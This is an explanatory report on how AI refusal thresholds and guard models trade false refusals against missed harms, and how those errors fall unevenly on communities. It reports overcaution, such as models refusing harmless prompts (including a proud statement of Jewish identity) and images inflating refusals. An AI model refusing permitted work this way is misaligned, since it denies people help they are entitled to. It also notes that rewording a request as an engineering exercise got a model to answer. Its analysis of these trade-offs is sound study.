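# Whose errors count: setting AI refusal thresholds when mistakes fall unevenly on communities

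## What a refusal threshold is and who pays for its errors

Chatbots decline some requests, and online platforms' filters block some posts. Most of these refusals depend on an estimate of risk. The refusal threshold is the level of estimated risk above which a system declines a request or blocks a post. A lower threshold makes a system stricter, because less estimated risk is enough for a refusal.

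Any such system makes two kinds of mistake. It can reject something harmless, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose or a rude joke between friends (a false refusal), or it can allow something harmful (a missed harm). Lowering the threshold increases false refusals and reduces missed harms, so whoever sets it also decides, knowingly or not, how much one mistake weighs against the other.

The mistakes also fall unevenly. Some communities write in dialects that filters misread, or use words about themselves that outsiders use as insults, and some are also frequent targets of abuse. An affected community is a group whose members write text that systems wrongly refuse, are targets of harm that systems miss, or both. People disagree about how systems should treat these communities. Some want to minimize total harm, which requires a cost ratio, the number of false refusals considered as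 bad as one missed harm. Others want equal error rates, extra weight for disadvantaged groups, respect for rights regardless of total harm, or a decision by the affected people.

### How a system comes to refuse

Many developers leave the decision to a guard model, a separate model that checks another model's prompts or outputs against a safety policy. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe how to get a score from a guard model. They gave the guard a text and the start of an answer, which stopped where the next word had to be "Safe" or "Unsafe". They then took the probability the model gave each word and scaled the two to add up to one. The scaled probability of "Unsafe" is the score, and by default the guard flags a text when the score exceeds 0.5.

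An operator can tune a guard of this kind without retraining it by moving the cut-off, but this can greatly reduce how much unsafe text it catches. Chegini and colleagues trained a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. At the default cut-off, it flagged 15.3% of safe texts and caught 76.9% of unsafe ones, on average over nine test sets. With the cut-off raised until it flagged no more than 1% of safe texts, the guard caught only 13.8% of unsafe ones, compared with 40.0% without the reasoning step.

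The difference arises because reasoning pushed the scores towards zero or one, even when the verdict was wrong. One safe text's estimated chance of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. A cut-off can only separate texts that have different scores. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found the same problem in a reasoning guard for text and images, where 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, leaving almost no room to adjust the cut-off.

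Some guards offer only coarse control over the threshold. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a guard that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe. In strict mode it treats controversial text as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. Which mode scores better depends on the test set. The report uses F1, a measure that combines catching harmful items with not flagging harmless ones. On one public set of prompts the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, while on another it scored 68.8 and 81.3. The people who labelled the test sets had drawn the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

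Other guards work from a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that take a policy and a text together, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. It contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which aren't given the rules and instead infer a boundary from thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a much smaller guard that also accepts a custom policy. Operators tune these guards by editing the policy, but they may still have to set a cut-off. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model uses the policy and the content to estimate the probability of a violation, and a threshold on that probability determines the verdict.

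Editing the policy changes what counts as harmful, whereas moving the cut-off changes only how sure the system must be that a text is harmful. Suppose a policy bans a slur outright. Members of the group it targets may use it among themselves for solidarity or pride, which makes it a reclaimed slur. A guard that blocks their messages has applied the policy correctly, so an evaluation against that policy will record no error, even though the people whose messages were blocked would count every one as a false refusal.

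In practice, developers change several things together. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one case. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. It accepted the many false refusals it expected because misuse of biology could be catastrophic. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses and retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In the company's tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often. In the announcement, Anthropic gives no matching figure for missed harm and says only that the classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin, this time against cyberattacks, knowing it would block some benign uses.

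A chatbot can also refuse requests itself, without a guard. Developers fine-tune the model to imitate example answers, some of which are refusals of harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough for the model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. The trained model has some probability of refusing any given request, but no single number inside it sets where refusal begins. "Threshold" here refers more loosely to the region of requests where the model starts to refuse.

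Tuning then means retraining on a different mix of examples, which also changes how the model handles other requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its refusal rate for such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but its refusal rate for the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set of harmless questions that look dangerous, also rose, from 2% to 74%. They had better results after adding pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one benign. On new pairs, refusal of the benign requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. *DataRx* (2026) found in three other models that adding safety examples generally reduced harmful outputs and increased false refusals. With one dataset, adding even more safety examples sometimes made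 the models less safe.

Wording strongly affects whether a model trained this way refuses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two differently worded requests for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when it began with "Tell me how to". If a change of register can affect whether a model refuses, a change of dialect might too.

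Some developers have trained models so that their tendency to refuse can be adjusted later. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), every training answer opens with a marker for either refusal or response. The operator can later use the marker to make refusal more or less likely, though the model's answer is not guaranteed to match it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was trained so that its refusal boundary can be made more conservative for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. It also reports more restrictive thresholds on some topics for users under 18. *RISA* (2026), a method for correcting a chatbot's refusals after inspecting its response, uses an explicit numerical threshold. Raising it could slightly reduce false refusals but could also let more harm through, and a single hand-picked value did not suit every model.

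### Two error rates, and how well scores separate

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless items that a system refuses. The missed harm rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Other names are common. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) uses "over-moderation" and "under-moderation", and *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses "over-refusal" and "harmful compliance". Na tested a guard that monitors a chatbot's answer as it appears and interrupts it if it turns harmful. At a cut-off of 0.5, the guard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers and 28.5% of benign ones, so its missed harm rate was 5.0% and its false refusal rate was 28.5%.

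Each rate has its own denominator, so neither shows how many mistakes people will encounter. When harmless text vastly outnumbers harmful text, most of what the system blocks can be harmless even if the false refusal rate is low. Both rates also require someone to have sorted the items into harmful and harmless, and members of the same community may disagree about which are which.

A threshold trades the two rates against each other, and separability determines how good the available trade-offs are. Separability is how well a system's scores distinguish harmful items from harmless ones, regardless of the threshold. Researchers often measure it by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items flagged, across every possible threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly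 chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. At an AUC of 1.0, some threshold makes no mistakes, and at 0.5 the scores are no better than chance.

The same system can have different separability for different material. When Na examined the internal state of a reasoning guard at the moment of its verdict, the AUC was 0.909 for text and 0.750 for images. Averaging the two would have hidden the weakness with images, and averaging across communities would likewise hide a weakness with one community's language. Outsiders often cannot check for such weaknesses. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that some commercial services return no probability scores, and without them nobody outside the company can calculate measures such as AUC.

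The two error rates together give a rough idea of whether a new model separates harmful requests from harmless ones better or only has a different threshold. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refuses more harmless ones. A stricter threshold alone would produce that pattern. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is also more helpful on legitimate ones, a combination that changing the threshold alone can't produce.

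### The writer, the target and the reader

A false refusal first affects the person who wrote the text or made the request, while a missed harm first affects the person or group that the text attacks or that someone could use the answer to hurt. Both errors also affect readers, who lose posts they might have valued, such as replies that argue against abuse, and see abuse that a filter missed. A reader who belongs to the attacked group is close to being a target even when the attack names somebody else.

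Both kinds of error can harm the same person. Suppose a gay man posts that his queer family is coming to dinner, and a filter that has learned to associate "queer" with abuse blocks the post. A stranger then comments under his photograph that people like him should not live near a school. The filter allows the comment because it contains no slur. A more lenient threshold might restore his post but would leave the comment up, while a stricter one might catch the comment but would keep his post blocked.

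Chatbots make the same sort of mistake. Al Hasan and Biswas gave Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, a message from someone who said they were proud to be Jewish and loved the Jewish people. The model declined to respond on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory, even though such a refusal protects nobody.

The errors also harm the operator, who sets the threshold. Chegini and colleagues warn that a guard that wrongly flags 10% of harmless queries could drive users away, and Hartmann and colleagues note that people also leave platforms that fail to protect them. But an operator who watches total traffic will hardly notice if a small community leaves. The people most exposed to the errors also usually have no formal say in the threshold. François and colleagues, reporting on a gathering of more than 45 AI experts and practitioners, list as one of the field's main gaps that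 the communities most affected by AI harms lack sufficient ways to participate.

Much of the evidence about these communities comes from the moderation of posts and less from chatbots that refuse requests, but a good part of it applies to both. The two error rates are defined the same way, and sometimes the software is the same. Hartmann and colleagues, who found both errors in an audit of five commercial moderation services, describe OpenAI's moderation service as the hate speech filter for ChatGPT. A guard that reads prompts also has to classify the same dialects and slurs as a filter that reads posts.

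The consequences differ more. A blocked post doesn't reach its audience, while someone whose request is refused goes without an answer but can often rephrase. An abusive post that gets through reaches its target directly, while a harmful answer goes first to the person who asked and may go no further. A chatbot can also do something between answering and refusing. Yuan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trains models to give general information and withhold dangerous detail. The reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. Findings about posts are therefore fairly good evidence about guard models that classify text in the same way, but weaker evidence about refusal trained into a chatbot. An error rate measured on posts can't be used as an estimate of the rate for requests.

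### An invented example with two groups

Suppose a platform has two groups of users and one filter. Members of group A write 9,000 harmless messages a day, and members of group B write 1,000. Each group is the target of 100 attacks a day. The operator can choose a strict, middle or lenient threshold, which applies to everyone.

| Threshold | Group | False refusal rate | Harmless messages refused per day | Missed harm rate | Attacks let through per day |
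|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | A | 10% | 900 | 5% | 5 |
| Strict | B | 30% | 300 | 15% | 15 |
| Middle | A | 4% | 360 | 10% | 10 |
| Middle | B | 15% | 150 | 30% | 30 |
| Lenient | A | 1% | 90 | 30% | 30 |
| Lenient | B | 4% | 40 | 50% | 50 |

Group B has the higher rate of both errors at every threshold, but the platform's totals make this hard to see. At the middle threshold, the filter wrongly refuses 510 of 10,000 harmless messages, or 5.1%, which is close to A's rate because A writes nine messages in ten. At the strict threshold, A receives 900 of the 1,200 false refusals, but a harmless message from B is three times as likely to be refused.

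In the example, B suffers more false refusals and more missed harms than A. Harmless messages from B tend to score higher than those from A, perhaps because of dialect, while attacks on B tend to score lower than attacks on A, perhaps because they use coded phrases. B's two sets of scores therefore overlap more, which is a fault of separability. If the filter were simply too suspicious of B, all of B's scores would be too high, for harmless messages and attacks alike. B would then suffer more false refusals but fewer missed harms than A, and a higher cut-off for B would correct the problem.

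Comparing the groups at thresholds where one error rate is equal shows the size of the fault. When the false refusal rate is 4% (the middle threshold for A and the lenient one for B), the filter misses 10% of attacks on A and 50% of attacks on B. When the missed harm rate is 30% (the lenient threshold for A and the middle one for B), it refuses 1% of A's harmless messages and 15% of B's. If straight lines join the points in the table to the two extremes of refusing nothing and refusing everything, the AUC is about 0.96 for A and 0.84 for B.

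A shared threshold for A and B removes this gap only if the AI refuses everything or nothing. A separate threshold for B could make one of B's error rates match A's, but it would move the other further from A's.

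## The case for minimising total harm

An operator who wants to minimise total harm adds up the harm from every error, whoever suffers it, and picks the threshold with the smallest sum, rather than starting from the gap between groups A and B. An insult that reaches a member of B counts as much as an equally hurtful one that reaches a member of A.

Each error is weighted by the harm it does. Missing a death threat is worse than missing a rude remark, and refusing to answer a nurse's question about a fatal dose is worse than blocking a joke. If an attack on community B does more damage because its members already receive so many, the total includes that extra damage. Counting it is different from giving B's losses extra weight because B is disadvantaged.

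The economist John Harsanyi defended this kind of reasoning in the 1950s. He argued that a rational person who had to choose a rule without knowing whose place they would occupy, with an equal chance of each, would choose the one with the best average outcome. For a fixed population, the same rule has the best total outcome. Minimising total harm also never makes one group worse off unless others gain at least as much.

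### From a cost ratio to a threshold

The operator needs a common unit to add the two kinds of error, so one false refusal counts as 1 and one missed harm counts as c. Suppose the filter gives each text a calibrated probability p of being harmful, so that, for example, 5% of the texts it rates at 5% are harmful.

Refusing a text is a mistake if the text is harmless, so the expected cost of refusing is 1 − p. Allowing it is a mistake if the text is harmful, so the expected cost of allowing is p × c. Refusing is cheaper when p × c > 1 − p, which rearranges to:

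**p > 1/(1 + c)**

If a false refusal and a missed harm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed harm is 20 times as bad (c = 20), the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the operator refuses many texts that are probably harmless. Out of twenty texts that each have a 5% chance of being harmful, about nineteen are harmless, but refusing those nineteen does less harm than missing the one harmful text.

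By the same formula, any threshold t on a calibrated probability implies a cost ratio of (1 − t)/t, even if nobody chose that ratio. A guard model with a default cut-off of 0.5 therefore weights the two errors equally if its scores are calibrated. The reasoning guards that Chegini and colleagues tested were often confidently wrong, so a score of 4.8% from them would not reliably mean a 4.8% probability, as the formula requires.

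### Why the rarity of harm matters

The formula has no term for how common harm is, because a calibrated probability already reflects this. Rarity matters when an operator compares error rates. In the invented example, users send 10,000 harmless messages and 200 attacks a day. One percentage point of the false refusal rate is 100 messages, which add 100 to total harm. One percentage point of the missed harm rate is two attacks, which add 40 when c = 20. So although each missed attack counts twenty times as much as a false refusal, the operator should accept a rise of up to 2.5 points in the missed harm rate to cut the false refusal rate by one point.

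If developers calibrate a filter on a test set in which half the texts are harmful, its scores will be much too high on the example platform, where harmless messages outnumber attacks fifty to one. With c = 20, the best cut-off on those scores is about 0.71, not 0.048. A text with a score of 0.71 is 2.5 times as likely to be harmful as harmless in the test set, but on the platform the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 20. This correction assumes that harmful and harmless texts look the same in both places and only the mix differs.

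Outsiders often can't tell how common harm is. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to text requests. On three of four commercially hosted models, this raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts by 23 to 51 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from refusing 12% of them to 63%. Refusals of plainly neutral prompts barely changed on most of the models. The image also reduced the success of harmful prompts by 5 to 18 points.

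Whether that trade reduces total harm depends on what share of such borderline requests are harmful. At c = 20, with the combination of these figures most favourable to the stricter behaviour (23 points of extra refusals for 18 points less harm), it does if the share is above about 6%. With the least favourable combination (51 points for 5), the share must be above about 34%. Zhang and colleagues grant that people may attach images more often in sensitive settings, which could justify some extra caution, but they could not measure this from outside the companies. They also found that an open model refused 29 points more of the borderline harmless requests when an image was attached, even though it completed only 2% of the harmful ones without an image and so had almost no missed harm left to prevent.

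### Totals for groups A and B

At the strict threshold in the example, the filter makes 1,200 false refusals and misses 20 attacks, so the total cost is 1,200 + 20c. The total is 510 + 40c at the middle threshold and 130 + 80c at the lenient one. The lenient threshold is therefore best when c is below 9.5, the middle one when c is between 9.5 and 34.5, and the strict one above that. With c = 20, the costs per day are:

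| Threshold | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Middle | 560 | 750 | 1,310 |
| Lenient | 690 | 1,040 | 1,730 |

The middle threshold has the lowest total harm, but B would do better with the strict one. Moving everyone to the strict threshold would reduce harm to B by 150 and increase harm to A by 440, so A's volume of messages determines the choice. When the cost ratio c is higher, between 34.5 and 108, B's exposure to attacks determines it instead, and the strict threshold has the lowest total even though A alone would do better with the middle one.

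Separate thresholds reduce total harm further. With the middle threshold for A and the strict one for B, the total at c = 20 falls to 1,160. Harm to A stays the same, so B gets the whole benefit.

The two groups need different thresholds because the same score indicates a different likelihood of harm in each. For A, the messages that the filter blocks at the strict threshold but allows at the middle one include 540 harmless messages and 5 attacks, so less than 1% are harmful. For B, they include 150 harmless messages and 15 attacks, so about 9% are harmful. The formula's 4.8% falls between these figures, so the operator should allow A's messages in this range and block B's. If the developers recalibrated the scores for each group, a single cut-off at 4.8% would make the same decisions here. Either solution requires the filter to identify which messages concern B, which raises legal and practical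 problems.

With separate thresholds, the filter would refuse 30% of B's harmless messages, up from 15%, while still refusing only 4% of A's. Someone who wants equal error rates would object to that gap. A defender of minimising total harm can answer that B is better off overall, but that depends on whose weighting of the two kinds of error the operator uses. If B's own members thought a missed attack was only eight times as bad as a blocked message, their total harm would be 420 under the strict threshold and 390 under the middle one. By their own estimate, the operator would then have made them worse off with a threshold it claimed would help them.

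### Capping false refusals

Operators who can't agree on a cost ratio can instead cap the false refusal rate and minimize missed harm within that limit. Chegini and colleagues did this when they limited their guards to flagging 1% of safe texts. The method comes from Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who showed in the 1930s how to find the best test under a fixed limit on one kind of error.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared caps of 4% and 10% on false refusals. The study used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a judgement the developer specifies, to screen prompts for a small open chatbot. Without Jev, the chatbot answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of 250 safe ones. With Jev blocking prompts at a cut-off of 0.5, the chatbot answered only 2.4% of the harmful prompts, but the two systems together refused 10.8% of the safe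 ones. Meeting the 4% cap meant raising the cut-off to 0.765, at which the chatbot answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts. The 10% cap allowed a cut-off of 0.51, at which it answered 2.4%.

Choosing between these caps still involves a cost ratio. Suppose real traffic had fifty harmless requests for every harmful one and the error rates stayed the same. For every 10,000 harmless requests, the 4% cap would then avoid 600 false refusals but let through about four more harmful requests than the 10% cap. It would produce less total harm only if the cost ratio c were below about 135.

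Caps can also fail on new data. Cognetti and Krishnamachari repeated the exercise, choosing a cut-off on 60% of the prompts under a 10% cap and testing it on the rest. The system refused 14% of the safe prompts in the test set. The sample was small, so some of the overshoot could be chance, but an operator who promises a cap needs to keep checking it on new prompts.

For groups A and B, a 6% cap on the platform's overall false refusal rate would lead to the middle threshold, where that rate is 5.1% and B's is 15%. A 5% cap for each group would protect B's harmless messages but would require the lenient threshold for B, where the filter misses 50 attacks a day instead of 30. At c = 20, total harm would rise from 1,310 to 1,600.

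A fixed cap also doesn't adjust to changes in the amount of harm. If attacks rose tenfold to 2,000 a day, the 6% cap would still lead to the middle threshold, with a total harm of 8,510, compared with 5,200 under the strict threshold. Someone minimising total harm would therefore treat a cap as a convenient approximation and revise it when conditions change.

### How developers weigh the two errors

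Developers mostly describe their priorities in words and rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm in the new version means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Accounting for consequences fits the total-harm view, but a firm boundary applies even when crossing it would reduce total harm.

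Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sought to maximize users' freedom "to the extent it is safe and feasible" and ranked instructions by authority. Users and developers could not override the highest rules, and if two of these conflicted, the model was to default to inaction. A ranking determines which rule prevails, but a model still has to judge how likely a request is to fall under the rule. Defaulting to inaction also treats refusal as the safer mistake, and someone minimizing total harm would want to check case by case whether it is.

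In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it prefers a chain of command to models that judge for themselves. It wrote that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Setting a refusal threshold still involves some of that adjudication, because the threshold determines how many harmless requests a model refuses to prevent one harmful use.

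Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models comes closer to a calculation. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic told the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given request and to choose the best policy for all of them. It said some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. In the formula, refusing at one in a thousand implies a cost ratio of at least 999. Anthropic also said that overcaution has real downsides. It allowed the model to help with some tasks even if most of the people asking had bad intentions, because the possible harm was small or the benefit to the others was large. The cost ratio therefore varies with the subject.

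*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposal for building rules into AI agents that act through software tools, gives a formula for expected cost. It multiplies the costs of wrongful blocks and missed violations by their probabilities and adds a third term for referring decisions to a human. In an illustration, Besanson sets the cost of a wrongful block at 1, a referral at 5 and a missed violation at 100. With these values, if referrals stay the same, raising wrongful blocks from 1% to 5% lowers the expected cost if it reduces missed violations by more than 0.04 percentage points.

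That last figure is a share of all actions, not of harmful ones, and confusing the two would make caution seem far easier to justify than it is. If harmless actions outnumber violations fifty to one, the missed harm rate as defined in this report has to fall by about 2 percentage points to justify the extra blocks. Besanson calls the costs illustrative, and a sample specification for a purchasing agent in the same paper uses a ratio of 50. The costs also include only the firm's own lost throughput and its regulatory and reputational exposure. A company could minimize these costs while ignoring serious harm to a community too small to affect its reputation.

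Besanson doesn't think a penalty is enough for every kind of harm. Suppose an agent gains G from a risky action unless it causes a violation, which has probability ε and a penalty of M. The agent does better by taking the risk whenever ε is below G/(G + M), so no finite penalty can rule the action out. With G = 1 and M = c, this is the refusal formula again. Besanson concludes that software should block strictly forbidden actions whatever the expected gain. But the software has to recognize those actions, and checks can fail. In Besanson's simulation of a purchasing agent, where the check missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, an average of 3.66 forbidden orders out of 1,000 still went through. Where recognition depends on an uncertain score, even an absolute prohibition needs a threshold, and only a threshold that refuses everything guarantees no missed harm.

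### The objection from inductive risk

Critics can object that a cost ratio is a moral judgement presented as engineering. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the underlying argument about science in 1953. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the possibility of such mistakes inductive risk.

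Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A guard model that returns a score seems to allow this, since engineers can supply p and somebody else can choose c. But Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that value judgements enter earlier, when scientists choose methods and describe their evidence. In one of her examples, a study of dioxin, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. People who label training data face similar doubtful cases. If they mark an ambiguous use of a reclaimed slur as abuse, the filter will learn to give similar messages a higher p before anyone has chosen c.

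Standard performance measures can also hide the judgement about how many false refusals a missed harm is worth. Cognetti and Krishnamachari found that Jev classified harmful prompts best at a cut-off of 0.60 when they used F1 for the harmful class. When they averaged F1 over harmful and safe prompts and counted the whole system's decisions, the best cut-off was 0.74. An engineer could present either number as the optimum without mentioning that judgement.

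Someone who favours minimising total harm can accept all of this and still defend publishing the ratio c, because people can dispute a published ratio more easily than one hidden in a default setting. Besanson recommends that each threshold have a named owner, a record of who approved it and a history of changes, which would give critics someone to question.

People also don't have to agree on an exact value for c. In the example with A and B, someone who sets c at 12 and someone who sets it at 30 would both choose the middle threshold if everyone has to share one. Their disagreement matters once separate thresholds are possible, because the best threshold for A is the lenient one at c = 12 and the middle one at c = 30. Publishing the ratio would let them discover this difference, though they would also need to see how the labellers handled doubtful cases.

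## The case for equal error rates

If everyone in the example has to share one threshold, the middle one does the least total harm. But at that threshold, B's false refusal rate is nearly four times A's, and B's missed harm rate is three times A's. People who want equal error rates think this is unfair to B, regardless of the total harm.

Much of the debate grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the software had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. The makers of COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races.

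### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the standard definition of equal error rates, which they call equalized odds. Among items with the same true status, the decision must be statistically independent of the group. For a filter, this means two conditions:

- P(refused | harmless, group A) = P(refused | harmless, group B)
- P(refused | harmful, group A) = P(refused | harmful, group B)

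The first condition makes the false refusal rates equal. The second makes the missed harm rates equal.

Hardt and colleagues also define a one-sided version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the good outcome. In lending, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in every group, but approval rates for people who would default can differ. For a filter, equal opportunity means equal false refusal rates. An operator could instead equalise only the missed harm rates, which would prioritise targets over writers.

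Equalized odds does not require the filter to refuse the same share of messages in each group. That is a different rule, demographic parity, which a perfect filter could break. In the example, attacks make up about 9% of the messages that concern B and 1% of those that concern A, so a filter that made no mistakes would refuse different shares but still satisfy equalized odds.

The moral argument is that if a member of A and a member of B each post something harmless, nothing they wrote justifies a higher risk of blocking for one of them. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend the general principle that a decision rule is unfair if it gives different statistical prospects of benefit or harm to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes.

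Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, cites a similar view of criminal trials from Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil, who hold that everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction. Hellman makes the narrower claim that a system should strike the same balance between false positives and false negatives for each protected group. Criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person, while airport security searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist. It would be unfair to judge white people by the courts' standard and Black people by the airport's. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, and treats a difference as a sign of possible unfairness, not as proof.

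Hellman's ratio would not reveal B's problem at the strict threshold. The false refusal rate there is twice the missed harm rate for both groups (10% and 5% for A, 30% and 15% for B), even though B's rate of each error is three times A's. The ratio can show that a filter leans more toward refusing one group than another, but not that it is worse at telling one group's harmful and harmless messages apart.

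### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS could both be right about the numbers because they measured different things. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no imperfect tool can meet both standards when the base rate, the share of people who have the trait being predicted, differs between groups.

For a filter, let p be the share of a group's messages that are harmful, f the false refusal rate and m the missed harm rate. Let v be the share of refused messages that really are harmful. As a share of all the group's messages, correct refusals are p(1 − m) and false refusals are (1 − p)f. By the definition of v, there are (1 − v)/v false refusals for every correct one. Putting these together gives Chouldechova's equation:

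**f = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × (1 − m)**

Suppose two groups have the same v, so that a refusal is equally good evidence of harm in both, and the same m. Then the false refusal rate f has to rise with p/(1 − p), the odds that a message is harmful, so if the groups' odds differ, their false refusal rates differ too.

In the example, the odds of an attack to a harmless message are 1 to 90 for A and 1 to 10 for B. At the middle threshold, the filter catches 90 attacks on A and refuses 360 of A's harmless messages, so 20% of those refusals are correct. To catch 90 attacks on B with the same 20% of refusals correct, it would have to refuse 360 of B's 1,000 harmless messages, a false refusal rate of 36% against A's 4%. If a better filter gave B the same error rates as A, it would catch 90 attacks on B and refuse only 40 of B's harmless messages. About 69% of refusals would then be correct for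 B and 20% for A. In the COMPAS data, the rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so wherever a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, their error rates had to differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, the average score of harmful items is the same in every group, and the average score of harmless items is also the same in every group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

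A few lines of algebra show why. Suppose harmful items have an average score of x in both groups, and harmless items have an average score of y in both. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its share of harmful items, p. So p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. If y is above zero, then p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so p must be too. If y is zero, then x must be 1, and the filter never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

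Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, found a weaker condition than calibration that can hold together with equalized odds outside trivial cases. But an operator who sets the threshold by the relative harm of wrongly refusing and wrongly answering a message needs scores that are true probabilities, and so still faces the conflict between calibration and equalized odds. With calibrated scores and unequal base rates, the operator can equalise an error rate only by refusing messages from one group at a level of risk it accepts from the other.

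### Filbert's grade and Hedden's coins

Some philosophers conclude that unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a teacher grading two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. So 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 wrongly get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 A papers in section 2 (40%).

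Filbert, one of the four, complains that being in section 2 made the mistake four times as likely. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1, where the same teacher would have read the same paper the same way. Long argues that members of a group can't complain that a gap in false positive rates is unfair if it gives them no reason to prefer being in another group. If the teacher graded section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 75% were correct, its false positive rate would rise only to 15%. Filbert would then be better off in section 2, even though its rate is 40%.

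Long argues that fairness depends on calibrated scores and on thresholds that reflect how bad each error is. Groups may have different thresholds if the errors harm them differently. But requiring equal false positive rates changes the thresholds regardless of how much harm the errors do, and can hurt the group it is meant to help. If courts used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

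A defender of equal error rates can reply that Filbert's risk depends on what we hold fixed. Given everything the teacher knew, a B had a 20% chance of being wrong, but a paper in section 2 that deserved an A had a 40% chance of getting a B. The 40% matters if fairness is about what people deserve rather than what the decision-maker can tell.

Moderation also differs from Long's case in a way that supports B's complaint. Filbert's paper would get the same grade in either section, but a harmless message from B may get a higher risk score because of its dialect. The filter might have let the message through if the same person had written it in A's dialect, so this writer, unlike Filbert, has a reason to prefer being in A. Long could accept the complaint but attribute the unfairness to scores that overstate the risk of B's messages, or to a filter that is less accurate than it could be, rather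 than to unequal error rates. Long accepts that even a calibrated process can impose more risk than necessary.

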